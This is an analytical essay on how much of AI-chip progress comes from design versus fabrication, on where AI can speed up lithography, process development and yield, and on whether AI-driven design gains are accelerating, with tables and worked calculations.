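Saving engineers' time speeds up computing only if better designs make chips much better. By Forethought's figures, a feedback loop based on design alone would require design to have supplied more than about a fifth of past progress. Estimates of design's share vary enormously. Two researchers at Princeton University found that most specialised chips owed their gains to better transistors, but Bill Dally of Nvidia attributes only a 2.5-fold improvement to the manufacturing process, out of his company's thousandfold gain.

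### Separating the two gains

A new chip usually combines a new design with a new process, so

total gain = process gain × design gain.

An engineer could separate the gains from fabrication and design by making the old design on the new process. Suppose the new chip is 12 times as fast as the old one, and the old design becomes 3 times as fast on the new process. The design gain is then 12 ÷ 3 = 4. The gains multiply, so they are easier to compare in doublings. A gain of 4 is two doublings and a gain of 12 is about 3.6, so design supplied 56% of the progress.

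The engineer could also make the new design on the old process. If the old process can't fit the whole design, that chip might be only twice as fast as the original, which would leave a process gain of 6 instead of 3. Both answers are valid because part of the gain required both the new design and the extra transistors. Companies rarely make either of these test chips, so researchers have to estimate how fast they would have been.

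### The accelerator wall

*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) estimated the gain from fabrication with a model based on the datasheets of 1,612 processors and 1,001 graphics chips. The model uses a chip's process node, die size, clock speed and power limit to predict how much work the chip could do, whatever its task. A 5 nm chip of 800 square millimetres, for example, could do about 1,000 times as much as a 45 nm chip of 25 square millimetres. An 800-watt limit reduces this to about 300 times, because the chip can't run all its transistors at once.

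Fuchs and Wentzlaff then divided each chip's actual improvement by its predicted improvement to get the design gain, which includes gains from better software and algorithms as well as better circuits. The table shows their results and how much further they expected each kind of chip to improve before transistors stopped shrinking.

| Kind of chip | Total gain in performance | Design gain | Further performance | Further energy efficiency |
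|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoders | 64× | below 1 for the fastest chips | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
| Graphics chips running games | up to 16× | 1.0–1.6× | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Neural networks on FPGAs | 9–24× | up to 6× | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |
| Bitcoin miners | 510× | 1.7× | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |

A design gain below 1 means a chip used its hardware less effectively than the oldest chip in the comparison. The fastest video decoder had about 36 times as many transistors as the 2006 decoder, each one smaller and faster, so it should have improved more than 64-fold. Among graphics chips, the first designs on a new process tended not to reach its potential, but later designs on the same process caught up. Over the whole period from 65 nm to 16 nm, design added little.

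Bitcoin mining chips are the clearest case because they all perform the same fixed calculation. They improved 510-fold, and better transistors alone would have made them 307 times better, which is about 8.3 of the 9 doublings. Design contributed much more earlier, when miners moved from ordinary processors to dedicated chips. That switch brought roughly a thousandfold gain, because the best dedicated chips were about 600,000 times as fast as an ordinary processor, while dedicated chips themselves improved about 600-fold per square millimetre.

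On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff describe the gains from specialisation as "non-recurring", because there are only so many good ways to arrange a given calculation on a given number of transistors. Designers find most of them once a task becomes important, and progress then depends on getting more transistors. The "accelerator wall" is the point at which transistors stop improving and little is left to gain from specialisation.

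The projections are now more dated than the historical analysis because they assume 5 nm is the last process, and TSMC has since started producing 3 nm and 2 nm chips. Some of the ranges are also too wide to be very useful. The projection for video decoders runs from 3 to 130 times, depending on whether performance rises in proportion to the hardware or only with its logarithm.

The method probably overstates fabrication's contribution. It counts increases in die size and power as physical improvements, although a company can choose a bigger or hotter chip without a new process. If designers double the number of cores and the chip becomes twice as fast, the model attributes the whole gain to the hardware, even though keeping the extra cores busy also takes design work.

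### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) tracks how much faster Nvidia's chips have become at running AI models. The K20X of 2012 could perform 3.94 trillion operations per second, and the H100 can perform 4,000 trillion. A later version of the talk, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), adds the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
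|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 32× |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Fabrication process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× |
| Two dies in one chip | none | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Multiplied together, the factors come close to the actual gains of about 1,015 and 5,080 times. By Dally's figures, the fabrication process accounted for 1.3 of the 10 doublings between the K20X and the H100.

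Shorter numbers save work because a circuit multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, as in long multiplication, so halving the length of both cuts the work to about a quarter. Dally's slides give 3.1 picojoules for multiplying 32-bit whole numbers and 0.2 for 8-bit ones, a ratio of 15.5. That supports his factor of 16, but only for the energy of multiplication. The H100's peak speed only doubles when its numbers shrink from 16 bits to 8. The Next Platform's account of the same talk therefore attributes a gain of 4 times to shorter numbers and 100 times to architecture. It still attributes 2.5 times to the process and clock speed, so the disagreement is about how to divide the design gain.

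Complex instructions save energy because a chip has to fetch and decode every instruction before doing any arithmetic. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction. A simple instruction performs one multiplication and one addition, which take 1.5 picojoules. The matrix instruction that Nvidia introduced in 2017 performs 128 operations for 110 picojoules. The energy per operation therefore fell from

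(30 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = 15.8 picojoules to (30 + 110) ÷ 128 = 1.1 picojoules,

a 14-fold saving. Dally's factor of 12.5 is plausible, though it is also exactly the number that makes the four factors multiply to 1,000, so he may have worked it out from the other three.

Dally's estimate of a 2.5-times gain from fabrication processes looks low. By TSMC's figures, moving from N16 to N7 cuts power by 55%, and moving on to N5 cuts it by another 30%. Together these steps make logic about 3.2 times as efficient, and Dally's estimate also includes the earlier step from 28 nm to 16 nm. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a transcript of a lecture in Singapore, he says that he based the figure on performance per watt and that the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than three times. A whole chip usually gains less than its logic does, which may explain part of the difference. Even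 if the true process gain were 5 times, design would still account for a gain of 200 times.

Some of the performance also came from using more power. Dally gives a 5,000-fold gain in performance between the K20X and the B200 but only a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, so the newer chip must draw about four times as much power. His factors for numbers, instructions, process and zeros multiply to 2,400. If they all measured efficiency, that would be nearly twice the actual gain, so his breakdown is best read as a rough guide to which changes mattered most.

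### Why the two accounts differ

Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied chips that do a fixed job, such as Bitcoin miners, which can't use shorter numbers because one wrong bit would make the answer worthless. Dally counts operations, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one even though it is much less precise. Counting this way is fair as long as AI models still work well with the shorter numbers, as they generally have so far.

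Dally also starts from a weak baseline. Nvidia designed the K20X for graphics and scientific computing, and it had no instructions for neural networks. Much of the thousandfold gain therefore came from adapting the chip to a new job, as when Bitcoin miners moved to dedicated chips. Fuchs and Wentzlaff, whose data ends in about 2018, also found that designs for neural networks were still improving, unlike those for the other three tasks.

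The two accounts even measure the process differently. The table in *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, shows what happens between 16 nm and 5 nm: circuits take up a fifth of the area, run about 2.5 times as fast and use a third of the power. Nvidia's P100, made at 16 nm, performs 21.2 trillion operations per second, so the H100 is about 189 times as fast. If the process gets credit for both the extra circuits and their speed, its gain is

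5.3 × 2.45 ≈ 13,

and design supplied the remaining factor of 14.5. If power is what limits the chip, the process gain is only 3 and design supplied a factor of 63. The first calculation is close to Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method without its power limit, and the second is close to Dally's. Design supplied at least half of the doublings either way.

### Gains that cannot be repeated

Shorter numbers were the largest factor in Dally's breakdown, but they can't get much shorter. Nvidia has gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Rounding errors also grow quickly at these lengths. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and by Dally's figures, rounding to a 4-bit whole number can change a value by up to 33%.

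Better number formats reduce rounding error without adding bits. Spacing a 4-bit format's 16 values by a constant ratio instead of equal steps cuts the largest error to 9%, although it makes addition harder. Nvidia's current 4-bit format uses a separate scale for each small group of numbers and a carefully chosen range, which Dally says makes it nearly as accurate as a 6-bit format. Such methods can make 4-bit formats more accurate, or perhaps make 3 bits usable, but they can't provide another 16-fold gain.

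Designers also have little energy left to save on instructions. Dally says fetching and decoding them now adds about 11% to the energy Nvidia's chips use for arithmetic, so removing this overhead would save only about a tenth of the combined energy. Skipping weights that are zero has more potential. Nvidia's chips can skip two of every four weights in a model, and some models might work with fewer nonzero weights.

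This fits Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument that each design gain comes only once. However, Nvidia has found a new one in almost every generation. Merritt reports in the Nvidia blog post *Heeding Huang's Law* that Dally expects the gains to continue. In his 2024 slides, Dally predicts another tenfold improvement in efficiency from number formats, skipping zeros and moving less data. That would be much smaller than the 1,250-fold gain of the previous 12 years.

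### What a new process adds to AI work

*Defying Moore* approaches the question from the other side, by holding the architecture fixed and changing only the process. Its model divides a program's running time into the shares spent on arithmetic, on waiting for memory and on other delays. Each share then shrinks according to how much the new process helps:

speedup = 1 ÷ (memory share ÷ memory speedup + arithmetic share ÷ arithmetic speedup + delay share ÷ delay speedup).

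Going from 12 nm to 3 nm makes room for 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits, each about 2.2 times as fast, so arithmetic speeds up 14.5-fold. Memory bandwidth stays the same in the model. For a language model that spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% on memory and 10% on other delays, which speed up about 2.6-fold, the result is

1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 2.9.

A 14.5-fold gain in arithmetic therefore becomes a 2.9-fold gain for the whole program. From 7 nm to 3 nm, the gain is only 1.45-fold.

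If memory bandwidth also tripled, the program would run about 5.9 times as fast. Faster memory doesn't need a new logic process, but it does depend on progress in making and stacking memory chips. The 2.9 figure is therefore a fair estimate of the logic process's contribution but understates that of fabrication as a whole.

*Defying Moore* also describes Galileo, a chip with an architecture suited to AI, and concludes that a 12 nm version could outperform Nvidia's 7 nm A100 and 5 nm H100. This would be strong evidence that design can make up for older fabrication technology, but the result comes from modelling, and nobody has shown that a finished chip would match it.

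### Nvidia chips that share a process

Comparing successive chips made on the same process is a more direct test, because most of the improvement between them must come from design. The next table uses peak speeds from Dally's slides and process nodes from his lecture.

| Chip | Process | Trillion operations per second | Gain over the previous chip | Main change in design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 28 nm | 3.94 | | |
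| M40 | 28 nm | 6.84 | 1.7× | Improved general design |
| P100 | 16 nm | 21.2 | 3.1× | 16-bit numbers |
| V100 | 16 nm | 125 | 5.9× | Matrix instructions |
| Q8000 | 16 nm | 261 | 2.1× | 8-bit matrix instructions |
| A100 | 7 nm | 1,248 | 4.8× | Skipping zeros |
| H100 | 5 nm | 4,000 | 3.2× | New 8-bit format |
| B200 | 4 nm | 20,000 | 5× | 4-bit numbers, two dies |

The step from the P100 to the V100 is the best evidence in the table for the value of architecture. The V100 is 5.9 times as fast at the same 16-bit precision. The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia made the V100 on a refined version of the 16 nm process and its die was about a third larger. Adjusted for die size, the V100 is still about 4.4 times as fast, a larger gain than the power saving from any single process step in TSMC's figures.

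The three steps without a change of node (to the M40, V100 and Q8000) together multiplied performance by 21. Almost none of the B200's fivefold gain came from the process either, since 4 nm is a modest refinement of 5 nm. But half of the B200's transistors are on a second die, which raises the manufacturing cost without making either die more efficient.

Peak speeds exaggerate what users gain. The A100's peak in this table is ten times the V100's, but *Defying Moore* reports that the A100 ran six standard AI applications only 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast. One reason is that the A100's peak in the table is for 8-bit operations with zeros skipped, which many programs can't use. Another is that the chip spends time waiting for memory.

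Software also adds to the gains. Dally's slides show that Nvidia's programmers made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on a standard set of training tests without changing the chip. The H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 was in the A100's earliest results. Comparing a new chip with an old one running old software can therefore greatly overstate the new chip's advantage.

Nvidia has also built an experimental chip on TSMC's 5 nm process that performs 95.6 trillion operations per joule, compared with about 9 trillion for the H100. Lower numerical precision and lower voltage could account for nearly all of this apparent tenfold gain from design. The experimental chip uses 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which could make multiplication about four times as efficient. It also ran at 0.46 volts for this result, which would reduce switching energy by another factor of 2.3 compared with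 a typical 0.7 volts. The lower voltage makes the chip much slower.

### Jalapeño against Blackwell and Rubin

In August 2026, OpenAI published measurements of its Jalapeño chip running three public language models, with Nvidia's Blackwell systems as the baseline. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The energy figures use each chip's rated power.

| Language model | Nvidia system | Tokens per joule, Jalapeño | Tokens per joule, Nvidia | Ratio | Shortest time per request, Jalapeño and Nvidia |
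|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85.4 | 45.0 | 1.9 | 1.03 and 1.80 seconds |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19.6 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 1.65 and 5.99 seconds |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18.2 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 1.56 and 5.31 seconds |

TSMC makes Jalapeño on N3P, while Blackwell uses an older 4 nm process from the N5 family. TSMC's N3E uses at least 30% less power than N5, which would make a chip about 1.4 times as efficient without any change in design. Dividing the ratios in the table by 1.4 leaves roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for everything else, including newer memory with nearly twice the bandwidth. The architecture may therefore have contributed only modestly to the peak efficiency.

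Design probably contributed much more to the speed of single answers. When both systems ran GPT-OSS at the Nvidia system's top speed per user, Jalapeño produced about 54 times as many tokens per joule. No recent advance in fabrication comes close to such a gain. But the Nvidia system is very inefficient at that speed because it can serve few users at once, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary use.

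Rated power complicates the comparison too. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts but drew at most 550 watts in these tests, and OpenAI gives no equivalent measurement for Nvidia's chips. The rating also excludes the power used by the rest of the system. Shan and colleagues put a full installation of 128 Jalapeño chips at about 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip.

Nvidia's Rubin is a fairer comparison for Jalapeño because its compute dies are about the same size, TSMC makes them on the same node, and it uses the same generation of memory. Shan and colleagues give peak speeds of 13,400 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the revised Jalapeño and 17,500 trillion for one Rubin die, which draws 900 to 1,150 watts. That works out to 19 trillion operations per joule for Jalapeño and 15 to 19 trillion for Rubin. Based on these peak speeds, the two designs are about equally efficient at Rubin's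 lower power setting.

Shan and colleagues report that, in actual use, Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in its best public results. Jalapeño did this without speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large model to check. Rubin's results included this technique, which typically cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five.

This is fairly good but early evidence that architecture matters on a fixed process. OpenAI supplied the numbers, although Shan and colleagues watched the tests in its laboratory. The tests did not include long conversations, which put more strain on memory and networks. Software for both chips is also immature, and OpenAI's programmers more than doubled Jalapeño's output at some settings in less than two weeks.

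Shan and colleagues also report that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much per megawatt as the GB200, but they used the GB200's results from 2025, when its software was much less developed. Their figure therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Jalapeño's lead, even though Jalapeño's best result against the GB200 at peak throughput was 1.9 times.

### What this means for AI-driven design

Measured in doublings, design supplied about 8% of the progress in dedicated Bitcoin miners, at most 18% in graphics chips, and between half and nearly nine-tenths in Nvidia's AI chips. Design's share in AI chips, the kind that matters for Goldie and Mirhoseini's loop, is well above the threshold of one-fifth, although that threshold is for computation per dollar and these figures measure speed. Fabrication has therefore not been the main source of progress in AI chips over the past decade. It is less certain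 that design can keep contributing as much, because its two largest gains are nearly exhausted.

The large gains came from architecture, meaning how many bits each number uses, what each instruction does and where the chip keeps its data. Shan and colleagues attribute Jalapeño's efficiency mainly to the local memory slices that its human architects chose and to a simpler network between the cores. AI's savings made room for about 11% more matrix hardware, whereas matrix instructions helped make the V100 almost six times as fast as the P100.

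AI has done some architectural work, such as ArchAgent's rules for fast memory and Design Conductor 2.0's accelerator, but the measured gains are either a few percent or lack a human baseline. AI could still help with larger changes. Dally says a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years to design, so architects can explore few complete alternatives. Some ideas are easy to test, such as a new number format, which needs only software that imitates it on existing chips and a check that AI models still give good answers. AI agents could run many such experiments, but no company has yet credited an agent with a new format or instruction that made a commercial chip several times better.

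## Whether AI can speed up fabrication itself

AI could loosen the limits that fabrication places on design by helping factories print finer features, waste fewer chips or develop new processes sooner. TSMC, Intel and Micron already use AI in their factories, but the largest gains they and their suppliers report are in computation, which is only one part of making a chip.

### Why a mask differs from the pattern it prints

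A mask that copied the layout exactly would print the wrong shapes. Light spreads out as it leaves the fine pattern on the mask, and the optics collect only part of it, so the image loses its smallest details. Corners come out rounded, lines end too early, and neighbouring lines can merge. The light falls on a coating called resist, which reacts where the exposure is strong enough. The printed edge lies where

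blurred light intensity = threshold of the resist.

Nvidia's Vivek Singh told DCD, a data-centre news site, that even a $300 million lithography machine lacks the resolution to print a modern chip unaided. Factories compensate with computational lithography, which calculates how to distort the mask so that it prints the right shapes.

The usual method is optical proximity correction (OPC). The software cuts the edges of each shape into short segments and repeats four steps, as Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*:

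1. Simulate the light and the resist to predict the printed outline.
2. Measure how far each printed edge is from its intended position.
3. Propose new positions for the segments on the mask.
4. Reject any move that would make the mask impossible to manufacture.

The size of each move depends on how strongly the print responds to the mask:

mask movement = edge error ÷ sensitivity.

Suppose a line prints 4 nm too short, and moving its edge on the mask by 1 nm (at wafer scale) moves the printed edge by 2 nm. The software then lengthens the line on the mask by 2 nm. This also changes the light that reaches neighbouring lines, so the software must simulate the whole area again. Mukhopadhyay's team used 16 rounds of correction and simulation in its conventional runs.

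Inverse lithography starts from the desired print and searches for any mask that would produce it, instead of only shifting the edges of the original shapes. The best masks often have curved shapes that no engineer would draw. They print more accurately, but finding them typically takes about ten times as much computation as OPC. Researchers have known about the method for two decades, but according to Nvidia, it was mostly too slow to use on whole chips.

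Even ordinary correction takes a lot of computing. Nvidia's H100 needs 89 masks, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA's cuLitho to Speed Up Computational Lithography for 2nm and Beyond*. Nvidia (2024) says that a typical set of masks can take 30 million hours of processor time or more.

### Faster masks

Nvidia's cuLitho software moves these calculations from ordinary processors (CPUs) to graphics processors. Simulating the light takes up about half of OPC's running time, so speeding up the simulation alone could at most double the speed of OPC. Nvidia also had to rewrite the geometry and rule checks for this reason. TSMC and Synopsys began putting cuLitho into production in 2024.

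Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, at Nvidia and the Belgian research centre imec, added machine learning to OPC. Their neural network takes the intended pattern and a simulation of its light as input, and predicts where the segments will end up after all 16 rounds. OPC starts from that prediction and needs half as many rounds. Because OPC still finishes the mask with physical simulation and rule checks, a poor prediction should mostly slow the process rather than spoil the chip.

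The table compares their results on 25 layouts with Nvidia's other figures. Correcting for focus means calculating a mask that also prints well when the wafer is slightly too high or too low.

| Measurement | Machine learning | Corrects for focus | Gain over CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with TSMC and Synopsys, 2024 | no | not stated | 45× for curved masks, nearly 60× for straight-edged ones |
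| imec layouts, 2026 | no | no | 34× |
| imec layouts, 2026 | yes | no | 57× |
| imec layouts, 2026 | no | yes | 14× |
| imec layouts, 2026 | yes | yes | 24× |
| TSMC's factories, 2026 | not stated | not stated | 20–50% better cost-effectiveness or cycle time |

Most of the speed-up comes from the graphics processors. Machine learning adds a factor of 1.7, not counting the time to train the network.

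The gain in TSMC's factories, which Nvidia (2026) announced in June, is far smaller than the others. Part of the gap arises because the figure assumes the same cost of ownership, and a graphics system costs much more than an ordinary server. But Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimate that a 57-fold speed-up makes each layer 5.7 times cheaper to compute, which is still a much larger gain than TSMC's 50%. TSMC may compare cuLitho with newer CPUs than they did, or still run part of the work on CPUs. Nvidia has not explained the difference, and the production figure is the better guide to what a foundry gains today.

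Faster calculation also saves less time on a chip project than these factors suggest. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues base their cost estimate on a data centre that corrects 30 full layers a day. At that rate, all 89 masks for an H100 would take about three days if the centre worked on nothing else. Chips usually share the computers, so correction takes longer, but the possible saving is still small in a project that lasts years. Foundries may gain more while they develop a process, because many process changes require them to redo the correction.

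### Better prints from the same machine

A factory can also use the saved computing time to make better masks. Wafers are never perfectly flat, so parts of each one are slightly out of focus. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues corrected their masks for three focus positions instead of one, and imec printed the patterns on real wafers. The depth of focus, the range of heights over which the pattern prints acceptably, grew from 59 to 80 nm. The average error in line width across that range fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nm.

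This is strong evidence because it comes from measurements on silicon, but the baseline masks had no focus correction because it would have taken too long on CPUs. At perfect focus, both sets of masks printed about equally well. The result shows the value of focus correction, not of machine learning. A wider margin could reduce defects, or let a factory print a layer in one exposure instead of two, which would eliminate a mask and several process steps.

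Better correction also lets a factory work at a lower k1, the process factor in the formula for the smallest half-pitch. The finest lines in imec's test repeated every 28 nm, a half-pitch of 14 nm, and the machine had a numerical aperture of 0.33. This gives

k1 = 14 × 0.33 ÷ 13.5 = 0.34.

Since k1 can't go below 0.25, even perfect masks could make these lines at most 27% finer in a single exposure. Software does not change the wavelength or the aperture, the other two quantities in the formula.

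### Recipes for etching

Lithography only prints the pattern. A wafer also goes through hundreds of other steps, such as etching holes and depositing films, and engineers have to find a recipe for each step that sets the pressures, gas flows, power levels and temperatures. They typically test about a hundred recipes out of trillions of possible ones, because each test on a real wafer costs more than $1,000.

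*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), from the equipment maker Lam Research, compared engineers with algorithms at this work. Both had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in a simulated process. Each recipe cost $1,000 to test, plus $1,000 for each batch. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. The algorithms, which started with no knowledge of etching, beat that cost in only 13 of 300 attempts.

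The cheapest approach was for the engineer to find a promising region and then hand over to an algorithm for fine adjustments, which cut the typical cost to $52,000. Handing over too early wasted tests, and handing over too late meant the engineer had already spent too much.

Halving the cost might not halve the time. The engineers tested about four recipes per batch, so $105,000 would pay for 21 batches. The algorithm tested one recipe per batch, and $52,000 could pay for as many as 26 batches. The contest is also three years old, and today's language models contain far more knowledge about etching than those algorithms did. Their recipes would still need testing on wafers, because the simulation left out much of the variation in a real factory.

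TSMC now runs some chemistry simulations for new materials 50 times as fast on Nvidia's hardware. This helps its researchers decide which materials to try, but the factory still has to test them on wafers.

### Defects and yield

Factories measure few of their wafers because measurement is slow and expensive. In ZDNet Korea's *세미에이아이, AI 포토 공정 수율 최적화 기술 선봬* (2026), a manager at an AI supplier says that factories measure about 1% of wafers in EUV lithography. If a factory measures every hundredth wafer, a fault could spoil nearly a hundred before anyone notices. *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) describes virtual metrology, which is meant to make up for the missing measurements by predicting the quality of every wafer from the machine's sensor data.

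Image recognition helps engineers sort defects. In *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection* (Kumar, 2026), a Micron director says machine learning made a "huge difference" in this work but gives no figure. *Image-Intrinsic Priors for Integrated Circuit Defect Detection and Novel Class Discovery* (2025) presents similar software that the company Amedac uses in production. Finding defects sooner helps only if engineers can then remove the cause.

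Over eight months, Intel used a group of AI agents to monitor important factory equipment. The agents found signs of trouble 30% faster and saved about $7.5 million a year in one case, according to 이 (2026), in *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감*. The saving is worthwhile but equals only about 2% of the price of one High NA machine.

The best measurement of yield, the share of chips that work, comes from a Hitachi ABB power-chip factory. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, trained a model on production data to find which steps caused most of the variation in yield. Engineers then changed those steps, and in a field experiment the factory lost 21.7% fewer chips than its earlier average. A later rollout to another product cut losses by 51.3%.

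The extra output depends on how many chips the factory was losing before:

| Yield before | Yield after losses fall by 21.7% | Extra working chips |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.2% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 60.9% | 21.7% |

AI could therefore help most when a process is new and yields are low. But a new process also has the least data to learn from, and Hitachi ABB's power chips are much simpler to make than 2 nm processors.

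### Tuning the process and the cells together

Foundries develop transistors, standard cells and wiring together, because changing one affects the best choice for the others. This is called design-technology co-optimisation. Engineers propose a change to the manufacturing process, redraw the cells, lay out a test circuit and estimate its power, performance and area before they make any wafers. Design tools can shorten this loop. If a tool like Nvidia's NVCell can redraw a whole cell library overnight, a foundry could compare many sets of design rules in the time it once needed for one.

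*AIなしではもはや限界 TSMCが明かすメモリー開発にAIが不可欠となった現実* (大原, 2026) reports that Jonathan Chang of TSMC described a related use of AI for memory circuits in 2026. Designers choose a width and a threshold voltage (the voltage at which a transistor turns on) for each of four groups of transistors. With five widths and four voltages, each group would have 20 options, for a total of 20^4 = 160,000 combinations across the four groups. A new process changes the best combination, so the search starts again.

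Fitting a chip design to a new process can take a long time without AI. Broadcom spent a year, in four three-month rounds, fitting one processor core to TSMC's 7 nm process. Faster tuning would let designers benefit from a new process sooner, but it would not make the process available earlier.

### Weeks for a wafer, years for a factory

An advanced wafer goes through thousands of operations, counting every cleaning and measurement. If it goes through 2,000 and each takes an hour on average, including waiting, the wafer spends about 83 days in the factory. TSMC uses graphics processors to plan the order in which wafers move between machines. If wafers spend half of the 83 days waiting and better planning cuts that waiting by a fifth, each wafer is finished about eight days sooner.

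These weeks also slow down research. A foundry that needs complete wafers to test a new process can run only about four rounds a year if each round depends on the last. With AI, engineers may choose better experiments and learn more from each wafer. They can also test single steps faster on partly processed wafers, but they still have to wait for a complete wafer to find out whether all the steps work together.

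New factories and machines take years:

| Change | Starting point | Production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first factory in Arizona | Construction began in 2021 | Late 2024 |
| High NA lithography at TSMC | Intel set up the first commercial machine in 2024 | Planned for 2030 |
| Larger masks for High NA | Leading chipmakers backed them in 2026 | Planned for 2033 |

The last two dates have not changed, even though the industry now largely agrees on the technology. Leong (2026) reports in *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck* that Samsung and TSMC committed in September 2026 to using High NA in manufacturing. The new masks will measure 6 by 12 inches, twice the usual size. Shilov (2026) warns in *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* that switching to them may take years despite the joint effort.

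AI could help with some of this work. TSMC is exploring FabTwin, a virtual factory where engineers could test machine layouts before installing the machines. That might prevent expensive mistakes, but builders would still have to put up the factory and suppliers would have to make and install the machines.

### From 30 months to 13

Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design, and then 12 months for the first silicon, testing and the ramp-up to volume production. The whole cycle takes

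18 + 12 = 30 months.

If AI cut the design time to one month, the cycle would take

1 + 12 = 13 months.

If design time fell from 18 months to one while fabrication and testing still took 12, the whole cycle would shrink from 30 months to 13. Design would be 18 times as fast, but the cycle would be only 2.3 times as fast. Twelve months is realistic for fabrication and testing, since OpenAI taped out Jalapeño in November 2025 and planned its first deployment for the end of 2026, about 13 months later. Once design takes a month, further gains have to come almost entirely from fabrication and testing. Cutting those 12 months by a quarter would reduce the cycle to 10 months, whereas designing the chip instantly would reduce it only to 12.

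A company could release chips more often by starting a new design every month, before the previous chip is finished, but each round of Goldie and Mirhoseini's loop would still have to wait for finished chips. In ten years, a 30-month cycle would allow four rounds and a 13-month cycle about nine. TSMC's main new processes now arrive about three years apart, so the 13-month cycle would allow two or three rounds on each process before a better one arrived.

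## Whether the gains are speeding up

Even if AI allowed nine rounds of design in ten years instead of four, progress would still depend on how much each round adds. AI-driven design would be accelerating if each round brought a larger gain than the last, measured against an equally strong baseline, or if gains of the same size came at shorter and shorter intervals.

### One saving or five

Suppose AI makes a circuit 10% smaller. The same area then holds 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 times as much logic. If AI saves 10% in each of five cycles, always starting from the design it has already improved, the same area holds

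1 ÷ 0.9^5 = 1.69

times as much. The table adds a case in which the savings shrink and one in which they grow.

| Area saved in each of five cycles | Logic per unit area after one cycle | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, then nothing | 1.11× | 1.11× | 1.11× |
| 10%, then half as much each time | 1.11× | 1.17× | 1.22× |
| 10% every time | 1.11× | 1.23× | 1.69× |
| 10%, 12%, 14%, 16%, 18% | 1.11× | 1.26× | 2.13× |

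The four cases are identical after one cycle. After two, steady and growing savings differ by only about 2%, which is less than the uncertainty in most published figures.

Saving 10% in each cycle compounds, but the gains speed up only if the cycles keep getting shorter. Such savings add about 4% a year with 30-month cycles and 10% a year with 13-month cycles. Moving from 30-month to 13-month cycles would raise the pace once, and it would then stay constant.

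Data from commercial chips so far supports only the single saving, the factor of 1.11. OpenAI's 10% saving in Jalapeño's matrix unit came from one design cycle, and its gain of up to 14% on AMD's graphics processor came from one round of changes. The first figure is the area saved across a whole unit, and the second is the best result on a score that combines power, performance and area, so together they don't show a rise from 10% to 14%. AlphaChip's lead has grown over several generations of TPUs, but only in wirelength.

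### Why firsts do not make a trend

News about AI in chip design consists largely of firsts, such as the first processor that agents designed from a short written request. Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *CHIA*, call such results "early and individual points". Each has its own task, baseline and unit, so a processor finished in 12 hours, a cache rule that is 5.3% better and a graphics block that is 14% better can't be plotted on one curve. Firsts also become more frequent when more teams try, even if the typical gain stays the same.

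Measuring a trend requires repeating the same test over time. Cui and colleagues built their software partly to make such comparisons possible. It records each step of an experiment and can block an AI model's access to reference designs it might copy.

### OpenAI's test of successive models

In November 2026, OpenAI published a test that compares several of its models on the same task. OpenAI gave the models the RTL of two open-source 32-bit RISC-V processor cores and asked them to make each core execute more instructions per second. The cores were PicoRV32, a compact core for FPGAs, and Ibex, the processor inside the OpenTitan security chip. Both are complete processors, but small ones of the kind used in microcontrollers.

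A change that lets a core finish an instruction in fewer clock cycles may also force the clock to run more slowly. The score therefore depended on both:

throughput = instructions per clock cycle × maximum clock frequency.

OpenAI measured instructions per cycle in simulation, averaged over programs that it hid from the models so that they couldn't tailor a core to them. It estimated the clock frequency with Yosys, an open-source synthesis program. The best throughput that OpenAI observed for each core scored 1.0. A design scored zero if it failed a correctness check or used more than 16 times the original core's area, and these zeros counted towards a model's average.

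In a second task, the models started from written requirements instead of a finished core. They also got templates for connecting the core to the rest of the system, but they had to decide how data would move through the core and how to divide the work into stages. There were 9,881 scored runs across the two tasks, two cores and various token budgets.

On both cores, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average at about 112,000 tokens per run, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra at improving the existing PicoRV32, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 发布芯片设计最新成果*. This is good evidence that the models are improving quickly at this kind of work.

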